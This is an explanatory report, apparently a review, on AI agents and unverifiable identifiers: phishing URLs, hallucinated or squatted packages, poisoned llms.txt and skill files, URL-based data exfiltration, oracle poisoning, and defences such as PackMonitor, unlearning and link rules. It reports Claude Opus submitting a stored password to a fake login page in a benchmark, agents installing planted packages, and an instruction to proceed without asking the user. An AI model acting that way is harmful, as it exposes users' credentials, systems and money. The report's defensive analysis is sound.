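To find out whether training helps, Kong and colleagues built their URL filter, URLGuard, by training Llama 2 7B, a small model that had accepted 95% of the disguised URLs on average. They used 280 examples, half malicious and half normal, each with a written explanation of why the URL was or wasn't safe. All the malicious examples came from the online shopping situation, and they tested the filter on the other nine situations.

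In seven of the nine topics, URLGuard accepted between 0% and 14% of the malicious URLs. It did much worse on music (61%) and weather (70%), which the researchers attribute to the small training set. Across all nine, the acceptance rate fell by an average of 81 percentage points.

Kong and colleagues conclude that the original models lacked knowledge about malicious URLs. That is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because they report no results for harmless URLs. Training may have taught the model to read addresses, or it may have made the model reject any address containing a long phrase. In the second case, the model would reject harmless links from news sites and shops, which often contain whole headlines or product names.

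The filter was also trained on disguises that the same team had produced by much the same method as the ones in the test. The paper acknowledges that the filter's performance on other kinds of attack is unknown. Such a filter has little to detect in a phishing site with a short, plain address, and nothing to detect in a genuine site that has been hacked.

### Phishing links in the middle of a task

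The models in MalURLBench were told to assess risk, but an agent sorting someone's email has a different job and may come across a bad link while doing it. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes SCAM, a test of this situation. 1Password sells a password manager, which agents may use to log in to websites on a user's behalf.

SCAM has 30 workplace scenarios. In each one, a simulated user makes ordinary requests, and the agent has simulated email, a web browser and a store of passwords. The material contains a danger that the agent is not told to look for. An agent scores highest if it warns the user and refuses to go on, and lowest if it does the dangerous thing without noticing. Eight models went through all the scenarios three times, then three more times with a security guide of about 1,200 words.

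| Model | Score without the guide | Score with the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 36% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | 95% |

These scores combine warnings with refusals, and some scenarios don't involve links, so the scores don't measure the share of phishing links that the agents avoided. In one such scenario, the user asks the agent to forward meeting notes that contain passwords, and without the guide every model forwarded them every time.

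One phishing scenario begins with a request to open a document that a colleague has shared. The link in the email leads to a fake copy of the company's file-sharing site, with a login form. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best overall score, opened the link, took the user's password from the store and submitted it. It then told the user that the domain did not belong to the company and that the page might be stealing passwords. 1Password has published a recording of an Opus run in this scenario, which used no real accounts or passwords.

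Opus explained the address correctly, so it had the knowledge that Kong and colleagues found missing in older models, but it applied that knowledge too late. With the guide, it flagged the link while summarizing the inbox and never opened it. The average score in this scenario rose from 13% to 100%. One of the guide's rules is to read a domain from right to left before opening the page. That rule would not have exposed the fake Wells Fargo page on Google Sites, because the domain really was Google's.

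With the guide, what Meller calls critical failures, such as giving away a password or card number, fell from 287 to 10 across all the runs. But the company that wrote the guide also wrote the test. The guide mentions none of the scenarios, yet some of its rules fit them closely, including one about reading a document before forwarding it. The improvement would probably be smaller with threats the company had not thought of. Meller also doesn't report how often the guide made agents refuse safe links, and users may learn to ignore an agent that constantly raises false alarms.

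### Spotting a bad link when asked

Meller contrasts the agents' failures with a 2024 study in which GPT-4 detected 99.6% of phishing websites, and 98.7% of the sites it flagged were phishing sites. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* quotes Meller as saying that every frontier model can identify a phishing page when asked.

This seems to conflict with MalURLBench, where models had to rate the risk and still accepted at least a third of the URLs. The results probably differ because the two tests supplied different evidence. A phishing page contains many clues, such as a bank's logo above a login form on an unrelated domain. The models in MalURLBench saw only the address and a message that often presented it as trustworthy. A good result on whole pages is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will make its first decision,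 which comes before it sees the page.

No published test has given the same models the same links both in a direct question and during a task, so the size of the gap is unknown, but the Opus run is good evidence that it exists. Newer agents may have narrowed it, since Claude Opus never fell for the fake deal in the November 2026 shopping test.

### Company files that point to unclaimed names

A website that an agent is right to trust can still send it to something the site's owner doesn't control. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which summarizes the site for AI models and lists its important pages. Jeremy Howard proposed the format in 2024, according to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), which examined 584,107 of these files. The files on software products' websites often include installation commands.

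In August 2026, Pandex researchers reported that they had checked 6,214 live domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found that some of these files named packages and domains that nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that 120 sites, or about 2%, had such a file. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives 237 faulty references, which is consistent with TechRadar's figure if some files had more than one. The two articles differ on the total number of files (8,265 and 8,565).

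A model may have invented some of the names, but more ordinary causes include renamed packages, expired domains, abandoned pages on free hosting services and typing errors. An agent can't tell from the file alone whether a name is current, and the relevant company's own website is usually the best place to check.

The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded packages that would report back to them when installed. The first contact came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar reports that a Fortune 500 company's systems made contact within an hour and that a few dozen more contacts followed. The researchers said that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes had all installed the packages. The researchers also found one name that somebody had already registered and used for real malware.

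Downloads soon after a package is published would alone be weak evidence that AI agents are installing it, because automatic scanners also download new packages. People also install packages by following faulty instructions. Eriksen of Aikido had earlier registered 14 npm names that ordinary documentation and scripts mentioned but nobody had registered. About six months later, those packages had 121,539 downloads.

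Linehan (2026) found in *We Analyzed 137K Sites* that 28% of the sampled sites had an llms.txt file and that 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. A faulty name in a typical file is therefore unlikely to reach an agent soon. Software documentation may be an exception because coding agents have a reason to consult it, and Linehan's overall figure doesn't show how often they do.

TechRadar suggests that companies clean up their files and that agents stop treating documentation as instructions. The first is simple, although correct names can later expire. The second conflicts with what users want, because someone who asks an agent to install a product usually expects it to follow the installation guide.

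### Text written to promote a package

The faulty names in company files were mostly accidents, but attackers can also write documentation or skill files to steer an agent toward their own package. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, describes a campaign called PromptMink, which ReversingLabs, a security company that sells tools to scan packages for such threats, links to a North Korean group. Over seven months, the attackers published 60 packages, some of them harmless-looking tools that brought in malicious ones. In February 2026, a code change that listed Claude Opus as co-author added one of these tools to a developer's cryptocurrency trading agent, exposing its users' wallets to theft. The listing shows that Claude worked on the change, but not whether Claude or the developer chose the package. Pezo infers from the packages' elaborate, boastful descriptions that the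 attackers may have been writing for coding agents, though such descriptions could also have attracted people. In experiments, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, found that small changes to a skill file could make coding models favor a chosen package when answering ordinary requests, and that the scanners they tried had difficulty detecting the changes. They tested open models, including Llama 3.1 and Phi-4-mini, so the results may not apply to the strongest current agents.

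## Checks made outside the model

A model that judges an address or a package by what it reads is relying on text that an attacker may have written. Ordinary software can instead look up the identifier before a person or an agent uses it. The main checks test for different things, and each misses some problems.

| Check | What goes in | What it answers | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
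| Existence check | The identifier | Does it resolve? | One lookup | Names that a squatter has registered, and real packages that do something else |
| Age and history | The registry's record of the package | Does this look like an established project? | One lookup, plus false alarms about new projects | Attackers who wait or fill in a convincing record |
| Blocklist | The identifier | Has somebody reported it? | Constant upkeep | Anything new or unreported |
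| Allowlist | The identifier | Has somebody approved it? | Human review, and a delay for anything new | Approved items that later turn bad |
| Limit on links | The address and where it came from | May the agent open it? | Some blocked or interrupted pages | Phishing pages from a permitted source |

### What an existence check stops

An existence check looks up a package name in the registry and blocks the installation if no such package exists. Suppose models mention packages 2,000 times, 5% of the mentions are invented, and somebody has since registered 1% of the invented names. On average, the check blocks 99 of the 100 invented names and lets through one, whose package could be hostile.

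Both percentages are close to what Churilov measured, but the 1% was a share of distinct names and the example applies it to mentions. The difference matters if squatters choose the names that models produce most often. In Churilov's data, an invented name came up about three times on average, while each of the 104 names shared by all five models came up about 26 times. If the registered 1% were all this common, between four and five of the 50 mentions would pass. Only one of the 25 names that people had registered was among the 104, so squatters do not seem to be choosing names this way yet.

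Registering a name also doesn't prove malice. If between one and 23 of those 25 registrations were attacks, the 0.5 in the example would include between 0.02 and 0.46 hostile packages.

The 5% figure may be too high for everyday work. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) found that recent models almost never invented packages on a standard set of coding tasks, after accounting for packages whose import name differs from their registry name.

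The result of a check can change over time. People later registered some of the names that had never been published, a median of 89 days after the end of April.

Looking up a name cannot show whether it is the package the developer needs, so the other 950 mentions in the example can also be wrong. If the model writes "tabula" when the developer needs tabula-py, the check passes the wrong package. Schipper found the same problem with haystack. On PyPI, that name belongs to a tool for searching the memory of a running program, while the well-known framework for building applications on language models is haystack-ai.

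An existence check can also flag a legitimate name or pass a meaningless one. Schipper collected the 34 distinct package names that appeared in a month of install commands from coding agents on one machine. The registries lacked only one of them, a tool that Schipper had written and never published. An early version of the collecting script had also picked up the words "installation", "both" and "binaries" from ordinary sentences, and all three were registered packages. Data from one developer's laptop are weak evidence about rates, but with millions of names taken, a stray English word has a fair chance of passing.

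### Age, maintainers and release history

Raj and Sahu added a second check for names that exist on PyPI, a small statistical classifier that uses ten features of the name and its registry record. Two of these features, the number of maintainers and the presence of a link to GitHub, accounted for 82% of the classifier's signal. A handwritten rule with only two features did equally well.

Over 385 runs, the two checks together flagged 179 package mentions. Of these, 89 were for packages that weren't on PyPI, and 90 were for real packages with a suspicious record. Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the models' invented recommendations were already on PyPI as squats or poor lookalikes.

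Raj and Sahu's list of flagged names gives reason to doubt this. The name pil accounts for 36 of the 90 flags, and faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage account for another 18. All six are import names, like OpenCV's, that correct code uses to load the package the developer probably wanted. Their software collected names from import lines as well as install commands, so up to 54 of the 90 flags may be for correct code.

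The software had a table of import names but consulted it only when PyPI had no package under a given name. Raj and Sahu chose this order because, if the table came first, a package that a squatter had registered under a common import name would pass automatically. But this order also makes the software flag correct code whenever somebody has registered its import name on PyPI.

Hillah and colleagues based their check on a package's age, number of releases, and author and summary fields. They ran it on 1,734 code samples from six models, about a third of them written for requests about obscure or invented libraries. It raised ten flags that an existence check could not have raised, all about the same two packages. They report that this difference is statistically significant, but their test counts the ten samples as separate evidence even though they involve only two packages.

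The check gave each of the two packages about a 30% probability of being a hallucination or a squat. Nobody has shown either to be malicious, and Hillah and colleagues stress that both may be legitimate new projects. Every new package looks like this in its first weeks, so a low score is a better reason for human review than for automatic blocking.

An attacker can also fill in an author's name, add a GitHub link and publish several minor releases. A package's age is harder to fake because the registry records the date of each upload, but an attacker can register a name early and wait. An age rule also would not catch tabula, which has been on PyPI for more than a decade.

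### Blocklists and allowlists

The two young packages were also missing from the main public blocklist for packages, which the Open Source Security Foundation maintains. Curators add a record for each malicious package they identify, and scanning tools check a project's packages against those records. A match is strong evidence that a package is malicious, because a person has usually looked at it, but the lack of a match is very weak evidence that the package is safe. Similarly, the scam databases would have missed about 60% of the flagged domains in Chen and colleagues' study.

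A blocklist is still useful after the registry has removed a malicious package. Models kept suggesting at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, and a blocklist that keeps such names will catch any that someone manages to register again.

With an allowlist, a company approves certain packages, often in exact versions, and its tools refuse everything else. The tools would refuse all 50 invented names in the example, whether or not somebody had registered them, and would also refuse tabula if the company had approved only tabula-py. The drawback is that someone has to review each package, and a developer who needs a new one has to wait. The exact version matters because a later update can make an approved package malicious.

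Allowlists are also the most practical of these checks for phone numbers and wallet addresses, whose holders the public can't look up. A company can restrict its support chatbot to numbers in its directory, and a payment agent can be restricted to addresses the user has already confirmed with the recipient.

Software that permits every name on a complete list of PyPI packages checks only that a name exists, because nobody has approved the names on that list.

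### How PackMonitor restricts what a model can write

An existence check normally runs after the model has written the name. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, moved it into the writing itself:

1. A parser follows the answer as the model produces it. It leaves prose and ordinary code alone and switches the restriction on when a "pip install" command begins in a code block.
2. Beforehand, the software has turned the list of package names into a map. For any beginning of a name, the map gives the characters that can still lead to a name on the list.
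3. The model computes its probabilities for the next token as usual. The software sets the probability to zero for every token whose characters leave the map, and picks from the rest.
4. A space or line break, which ends the name, is available only when the characters so far form a complete name on the list.
5. The restriction starts again for each further package in the command and switches off at the end of the line.

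If the list contained only pandas, pillow and plotly, a model that had written "pl" could only complete the name as "plotly", even if it would otherwise have written something else.

Liu and colleagues used a list of 706,618 PyPI package names and tested five open models with 1,000 rounds of requests each. They compared PackMonitor with two older methods, retrieval and self-checking. Retrieval searches an index of real packages and adds the results to the request. In self-checking, the model reviews and revises its own answer. The table gives the share of recommended packages that were invented.

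| Model | No defense | Retrieval | Self-checking | Both | PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 6.17% | 0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 1.30% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 2.54% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 4.34% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 4.76% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the model can't finish a name that is missing from the list. The more informative result is that PackMonitor added only 0.06 to 0.58 seconds to an average answer, an increase of 7% to 28%. Building the map takes about four seconds, but the software does this once and then loads a saved copy in less than a tenth of a second.

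The models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, did not change, which shows that the parser does not affect ordinary code. The scores don't measure whether the packages are the right ones, because HumanEval problems rarely call for an install command and the restriction would hardly ever have switched on.

That gap matters because PackMonitor changes what happens to the 49.5 invented names that an ordinary existence check would stop. The ordinary check gives the developer an error and a reason to look for the right package, whereas PackMonitor makes the model write some real name instead, and that package installs. The replacement may be what the developer needed, or it may be another tabula. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often it was right.

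The guarantee also depends on the list. If the list is out of date, the model can't name packages published since, and it can still name packages that the registry has removed. If a squatter registered an invented name before the list was made, the name is on the list and PackMonitor permits it. In the worked example, a fresh list lets through the same 0.5 mentions as an existence check. An older list would keep out packages that squatters registered later, but it would also exclude legitimate new ones. A company could avoid most of these problems by supplying its own list of approved packages, which PackMonitor also accepts.

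The tested version covers only "pip install" commands in chat answers, not the files where projects usually list their packages or the work of coding agents. It also needs access to the model's token probabilities at every step. A developer can therefore add it to a model running on their own machine, but the company behind a commercial chatbot would have to add it to that chatbot.

### Retrieval, self-checking and other ways of choosing tokens

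*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, released in August 2026, is a larger test of defenses that leave the model's weights unchanged. It covers eight open models with one to eight billion parameters and 1,000 requests in each of four programming languages (Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust). The defenses tested are retrieval, self-checking and five ways of picking the next token. The simplest of the five, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token. Others compare the model's prediction with that of a weaker model or its own earlier layers, or use a second model when the first is unsure.

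On average, 29.7% of the recommended packages were invented when no defense was used. Retrieval reduced this to 18.1%, while self-checking and greedy decoding each reduced it to 25.6%. DoLa, one of the methods that compare layers, raised it to 38.0%, mostly because it failed badly on the two DeepSeek models.

Retrieval lowered the rate in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and language, and had the lowest rate of any method in 19. But in JavaScript it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, and the average across all eight rose by 12.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect the cause was the index of npm packages or the way they searched it. A developer who adds retrieval therefore has to test it separately for each language.

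The effects on code quality were mixed, and the researchers did not test retrieval on complete programs. Ordinary and greedy decoding produced almost no syntax errors in six of the eight models. More elaborate ways of choosing tokens often introduced errors, and with one of them, 29% of DeepSeek 6.7B's Rust programs failed to parse. Self-checking kept the syntax clean, but an automatic scanner found more bad coding patterns in the code. The researchers also scored how well the recommended packages fitted the task, and on that measure greedy decoding offered the best balance. It needs no extra computation, though the gain is small.

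The ranking changed when the request named a package that did not exist and told the model to use it. An agent faces a similar situation when it follows a faulty instruction file like the ones that spread react-codeshift. Mistral 7B, the best model under normal conditions, had invented 8% to 25% of its packages, depending on the language, but now invented 47% to 77%. Retrieval or self-checking gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations, while changing how the model chose tokens gave little protection. Retrieval reduced Gemma 4B's rate in Python from 77.2% to 11.4%, but no method brought Gemma 1B's rate in Ruby below 83.7%.

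Asking for another answer after a failed check often doesn't help. Raj and Sahu had Llama 3.1 8B answer 300 requests, about a third of them written to provoke invented names. Their checks rejected 114 first answers, and a retry fixed 28 of these. A larger model from the same family then received 85 of the remaining requests and fixed 14. Some of the rejections were probably false alarms about import names, which a retry would tend to trigger again. A product still needs a plan for when every attempt fails, such as warning users not to install the package.

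### Training a model to stop inventing names

Developers can also use the registry during training so that the model invents fewer names. The obvious method is fine-tuning, or further training, on answers that contain only real packages. The table compares it with two newer methods. The rows come from different studies with different requests and coding tests, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

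| Method | Model | Packages invented, before | After | Change in coding score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.1% | 2.7% | −26.9 |
| Fine-tuning | CodeLlama 7B | 26.3% | 10.3% | −14.0 |
| Model editing | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 44.1% | 17.1% | −1.4 |
| Model editing | Qwen3 8B | 45.6% | 9.3% | −1.4 |
| Model editing | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 19.6% | +0.6 |
| Unlearning | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.2% | 2.6% | +1.6 |
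| Unlearning | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 27.8% | 6.1% | −4.2 |

*PackMonitor* reports that in the 2024 study of invented packages, DeepSeek-Coder solved 72.6% of the HumanEval problems before fine-tuning and 45.7% after it. For most users, that loss outweighs the benefit of fine-tuning.

Model editing changes a small part of the network. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called BOUND. It first measures which parts of the network most affect the model's preference for invented package names over real ones. It then attaches small trainable additions to the top five parts and trains only these additions, on 50 requests. The training makes real names more likely and invented ones less likely, and penalizes other changes in the model's predictions. The additions take up less than a megabyte.

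The starting rates are high because the researchers kept only requests for which a model invented a name in more than half of its answers. The effect was also weaker outside the training task. When the models wrote whole programs, the average share of invented packages fell only from 26.2% to 22.8%.

The same study shows most clearly why such rates can mislead on their own, since a model that stops recommending packages has a hallucination rate of zero. An older editing method, ROME, cut the share of Llama 3.1's answers with an invented package from 84% to 16%, but it also cut the share with any real package from 82% to 1.5%. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned Llama for install commands, it named no packages, real or invented.

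Unlearning trains a model to suppress particular outputs. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) applies it in a loop. The model answers coding requests, and software checks each package name against a saved copy of the PyPI list. Training then makes real names more likely and invented names less likely, while keeping the model's other outputs close to the original. When a request stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the loop continues.

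The training had to keep the model's behavior on the other tokens unchanged. An early version left those tokens out of the training, and the model became much worse at coding and sometimes kept writing without stopping.

The 88% reduction for the smaller model is impressive, but the test was narrow. The researchers trained on 20 requests, chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested on two new wordings of each. The result shows that the effect holds when a request is reworded, but not whether it holds for a new programming task, which BOUND's test did cover. Both studies used only Python and fairly small open models.

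*LLM Ghostbusters* recommends using unlearning in addition to checks at the time of use, because some invented names remain after unlearning. If unlearning cut the 50 invented mentions in the worked example by 88%, to six, and 1% of those were registered, an existence check would pass 0.06 invented mentions on average instead of 0.5. Unlearning also protects people who run the model without any check.

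### Oracle poisoning

In this kind of training, the registry is the oracle, the source that labels each name as real or invented. *LLM Ghostbusters* points out that a squatter can reverse a label, which it calls oracle poisoning. If a model often invents a certain name, a squatter can register it before the developers save their copy of the package list. The software then labels the name as real, so training makes the model more likely to recommend the squatter's package. Nothing in the training loop would reveal this, because the name is scored like any other real package name.

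A malicious package can pass an existence check only until the registry removes it. Poisoned training has a longer effect, because the model stays biased toward the package's name until somebody retrains it, and it may spread the name through code that people publish.

Based on Churilov's registration count, a training run with thousands of invented names could easily reinforce a few bad ones. Squatters who registered the most common invented names would have a larger effect.

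*LLM Ghostbusters* recommends auditing the saved list for such registrations before training. BOUND includes a simpler protection, although it introduced the rule for another purpose. It counts a package as real only if the package had a release before the model's training data ended, so a name that the model invented and somebody registered afterward still counts as invented. The rule would not catch a squatter who registered a name before that date. It also wrongly treats legitimate new packages as invented, which is a smaller problem in training than in daily use.

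### Which links an agent may open

No registry lists all legitimate web pages, so the companies that make agents limit where an address may come from. Their published rules mainly cover data leaks, a different danger from phishing.

An agent can leak data just by requesting an address, whereas in phishing the harm comes from the page. If hidden text on a web page causes the agent to open a link to an attacker's site with the user's private details added to the end of the address, the attacker's server receives those details with the request, even if the linked page is blank.

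In *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), OpenAI explains that an agent may open an address automatically if that exact address is already in an index of public pages. The crawler that compiles the index has no access to users' conversations, so an address containing one user's private details would not normally be in it. If the address is not in the index, the agent tries another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open it. OpenAI rejected the simpler rule of trusting well-known domains, partly because many of them can forward a visitor to another site. It says that passing the check does not mean a page's content is trustworthy.

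According to Anthropic's documentation, the web fetch tool that developers can give to its model Claude opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for instance in the user's message or in search results, and not addresses that Claude has composed itself. Developers can also add an allowlist or a blocklist of domains, though Anthropic warns that some risk of data leaks remains. This restriction covers only the web fetch tool, so an agent that can also run commands needs separate limits on its network access.

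| Address | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's address to which the agent has added private data | Stops it or warns the user | Stops it |
| A domain that the model has invented | Stops it or warns the user, unless the crawler has found the page | Stops it |
| A phishing page from a web search | Permits it if the page is in the index | Permits it |
| A phishing link in an email that the agent is reading | Permits it if the page is in the index | Permits it |

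Both rules therefore catch most invented addresses, although neither company designed its rule for that purpose. They do much less to stop phishing. The fake Wells Fargo page on Google Sites came from a search, so Anthropic's rule would permit it, and OpenAI's would too once the crawler had recorded the page.

Protection against phishing has to check that an address belongs to the organization the user meant. A password manager can do this if it releases a saved password only to the domain where the user saved it. It would withhold the password from the Google Sites page, because the customer saved it on the bank's own domain. It would also have stopped Claude Opus from giving away the password in 1Password's test.

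## What a model should do with an identifier it cannot verify

A password manager can withhold a password from the wrong site, but most products have no comparable check for a phone number or a wallet address. The model has to respond with whatever evidence it has, and it has six main options:

- give the identifier
- give it along with its source
- look it up first
- ask the user
- point to a route the user can trust, such as the number on a bank card
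- withhold it

Giving the source helps only if the intended party controls it, and in Seer's test of support numbers most citations led to third-party sites. Asking the user works when the doubt is about what they want, such as which of two similarly named projects to download, but it works badly when the doubt is about who controls a phone number. The user asked the chatbot because they didn't know.

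### Four requests

| Request | Where to look first | If that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's login page | The bank's own domain, confirmed by something other than the search result | Send the user to the bank's app or the address on a statement |
| A support number | The contact page on the company's own site | Send the user to the number on a card or bill, or to the chat in the company's app |
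| A package to install | The registry's record and the project's own documentation | Describe what the package needs to do and leave out the install command |
| A payment address | An address the user has already confirmed with the recipient | Don't pay, and ask the user to get the address from the recipient |

A model should be strictest with wallet addresses and never write one from memory, because money sent to an invented address is almost certainly lost. If a model leaves out an install command, a developer spends a few minutes searching for the package, whereas a wrong package can run code as soon as it installs.

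Support numbers are harder to handle because even a trusted source may not provide a current number. The number on Marcia Hannon's airline tickets was out of date. Some companies offer no phone support, and a model that learns this from the company's site should tell the user instead of looking for a number elsewhere.

A model may give the correct login page for a very large bank so often that sending the user elsewhere to find it wastes their time.

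### When to answer directly

Let p be the chance that the identifier is wrong, L the average loss when it is, and c the cost of sending the user elsewhere. Giving the identifier costs the user p × L on average, so the model should answer directly only when

`p < c / L`

If looking up an identifier costs the user $1 worth of time and a wrong one costs $500, the model should give an unverified identifier only when the chance of error is below 0.2%, or one in 500.

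L is an average over all wrong identifiers, including harmless ones. If one wrong support number in ten reached a fraudster who took $5,000, and the other nine reached nobody, L would be about $500. For a wallet payment, L is close to the full amount, so the limit for a $10,000 payment is 0.01%.

The formula assumes that the detour is safe. If the user has a chance q of ending up with an equally harmful identifier anyway, the model should answer directly when p is below c/L + q. With q at 1%, the limit in the first example rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. An invented example compares four responses to a request for a support number, with L at $500:

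| Response | Cost in time | Chance of a wrong number | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the number from memory | $0 | 5% | $25.00 |
| Look it up on the company's site, then give it | $0.05 | 0.1% | $0.55 |
| Point to the number on the card | $1.00 | 0.01% | $1.05 |
| Withhold it and suggest nothing | $1.00 | 1% | $6.00 |

Looking up the number costs the least here. Withholding it costs nearly six times as much as pointing to the card, because the user then searches alone. If the number from memory were wrong only 0.05% of the time, giving it would cost $0.25, less than any other option in the table.

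### Why p is hard to know

The model can't just report the probability that an identifier is correct, since its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. Published error rates don't provide that probability either, since many come from requests that researchers chose because they tend to cause errors.

Measuring the error rate p directly takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.2%, a tester needs about 1,500 answers without an error, because 0.998 to the power of 1,500 is about 5%. For a limit of 0.01%, the tester needs about 30,000. The test questions also have to resemble the user's request, since a perfect record on large banks would be weak evidence of accuracy on a regional credit union.

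The rate also changes after the test, because phone companies reassign numbers. Attackers respond to what models do. If a squatter registers a package name that a model often invents, p stays the same, but L rises from the harm of an error message to the harm of a break-in.

A product maker can still sort identifiers into rough classes and measure how reliable each class is. A phone number from the company's own contact page is probably far safer than one from a directory, and both are safer than one from the model's memory. These rough classes are often enough to choose between the responses in the table.

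### Agents that act without a human

A person who reads an answer before using it may notice that an identifier is wrong. If users catch four out of five wrong identifiers, the expected loss falls by 80%, and the limit in the first example rises from 0.2% to 1%. An agent that acts alone has no one to check the identifier, so its limit stays at 0.2%. The loss may also be larger, because the agent may have access to the user's files, passwords or money.

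AI agents can increasingly spend users' money. *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) reports on a new Wallet feature that lets ChatGPT's agents make purchases for users. *Q&A* (Sandle, 2026) argues that businesses need controls to stop automation from turning small mistakes into large financial problems. The risk is greater with identifiers because an agent can use the same invented name for thousands of users before anyone reads it.

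Asking for approval can also hold up the work. Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* quotes a passage that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced as part of its own instructions. According to the passage, the user is not watching and asking questions "will block the work". Milco had looked into this out of frustration with an agent that kept doing things nobody had approved, so the instruction has drawbacks too.

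If a stalled overnight job costs the user $20, then c is $20 and the limit for a $500 loss rises to 4%. But an agent can usually avoid most of that cost by leaving the one package uninstalled, finishing the rest of the job and asking the user at the end. Milco describes the passage as covering reversible decisions, but removing a package doesn't reverse its installation, because its setup script has already run.

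### Developers' written rules on guessed links

Anthropic appears to have a rule about guessed links in Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. The rule is in two third-party copies of the prompt, one in nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* (February 2026) and one in the undated *Claude Code System Prompt*. Both tell Claude to "NEVER generate or guess URLs" for the user unless it is confident that the URLs are for helping with programming. The second copy also lets Claude use URLs from the user's messages or local files.

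The exception depends on what a URL is for and doesn't require the URL to be correct. An address for downloading a GitHub project is clearly for programming, but models without search usually got the owner wrong when the project was new. A local file can also contain someone else's mistake. The rule covers only URLs, so it doesn't apply to guessed package names.

Mintlify's *Claude Desktop*, an unofficial copy of another Claude prompt, has a broader rule against guessing missing parameters in tool calls. A repository's owner would count as missing if the user gave only the project's name. But a model may produce the wrong owner without any sign that it is guessing.

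nilenso suggests that the capital letters and the position at the top of the prompt point to a strong learned tendency to invent links. The article is open about this being a conjecture. An older line dealt with a related problem: Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's Alex Albert on an addition from March 2024, which had Claude explain that it could not open links and ask the user to paste in the text.

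### Rules on uncertain facts and irreversible actions

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. An early version listed "Express uncertainty" among its defaults, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The October 2025 version includes expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of errors (OpenAI, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*. In the October 29, 2026 version, honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

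Anthropic similarly writes in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) that it wants Claude to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest". Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated" among the parts of the constitution's honesty section. A calibrated model would claim only as much confidence in a phone number as its record justified. However, these general principles don't specify how sure a model must be before it gives the number at all.

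The rules on irreversible actions are more specific. In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle that models should minimize and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) reports that Anthropic tightened Claude Code's prompt the same month to bar irreversible commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly requests them. This rule protects the user's own work but doesn't restrict whose code the agent downloads.

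*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example from the October 2026 Model Spec in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. This is a good rule, because a change of bank details is a common sign of invoice fraud and the agent can detect the change by comparing two strings. The rule doesn't help with a first payment to a new recipient, because there are no earlier details to compare.

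Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets that the same update moved the principle on side effects down to a level that users can explicitly override. According to Claude Opus, which Mowshowitz consulted, the move changed nothing in practice, given what users could already do. Allowing the override seems reasonable for someone who knowingly accepts the risk to their own money. It is harder to defend if the agent treats a vague "just get it done" as permission, though under the same version the model is supposed to check with the user when instructions are unclear.

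In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in details that the user left out while carefully controlling real-world side effects. These expectations conflict when the user doesn't name a repository's owner, because filling in the wrong one can have serious side effects.

### What models do in practice

None of these documents is evidence of what models do. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI acknowledges its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

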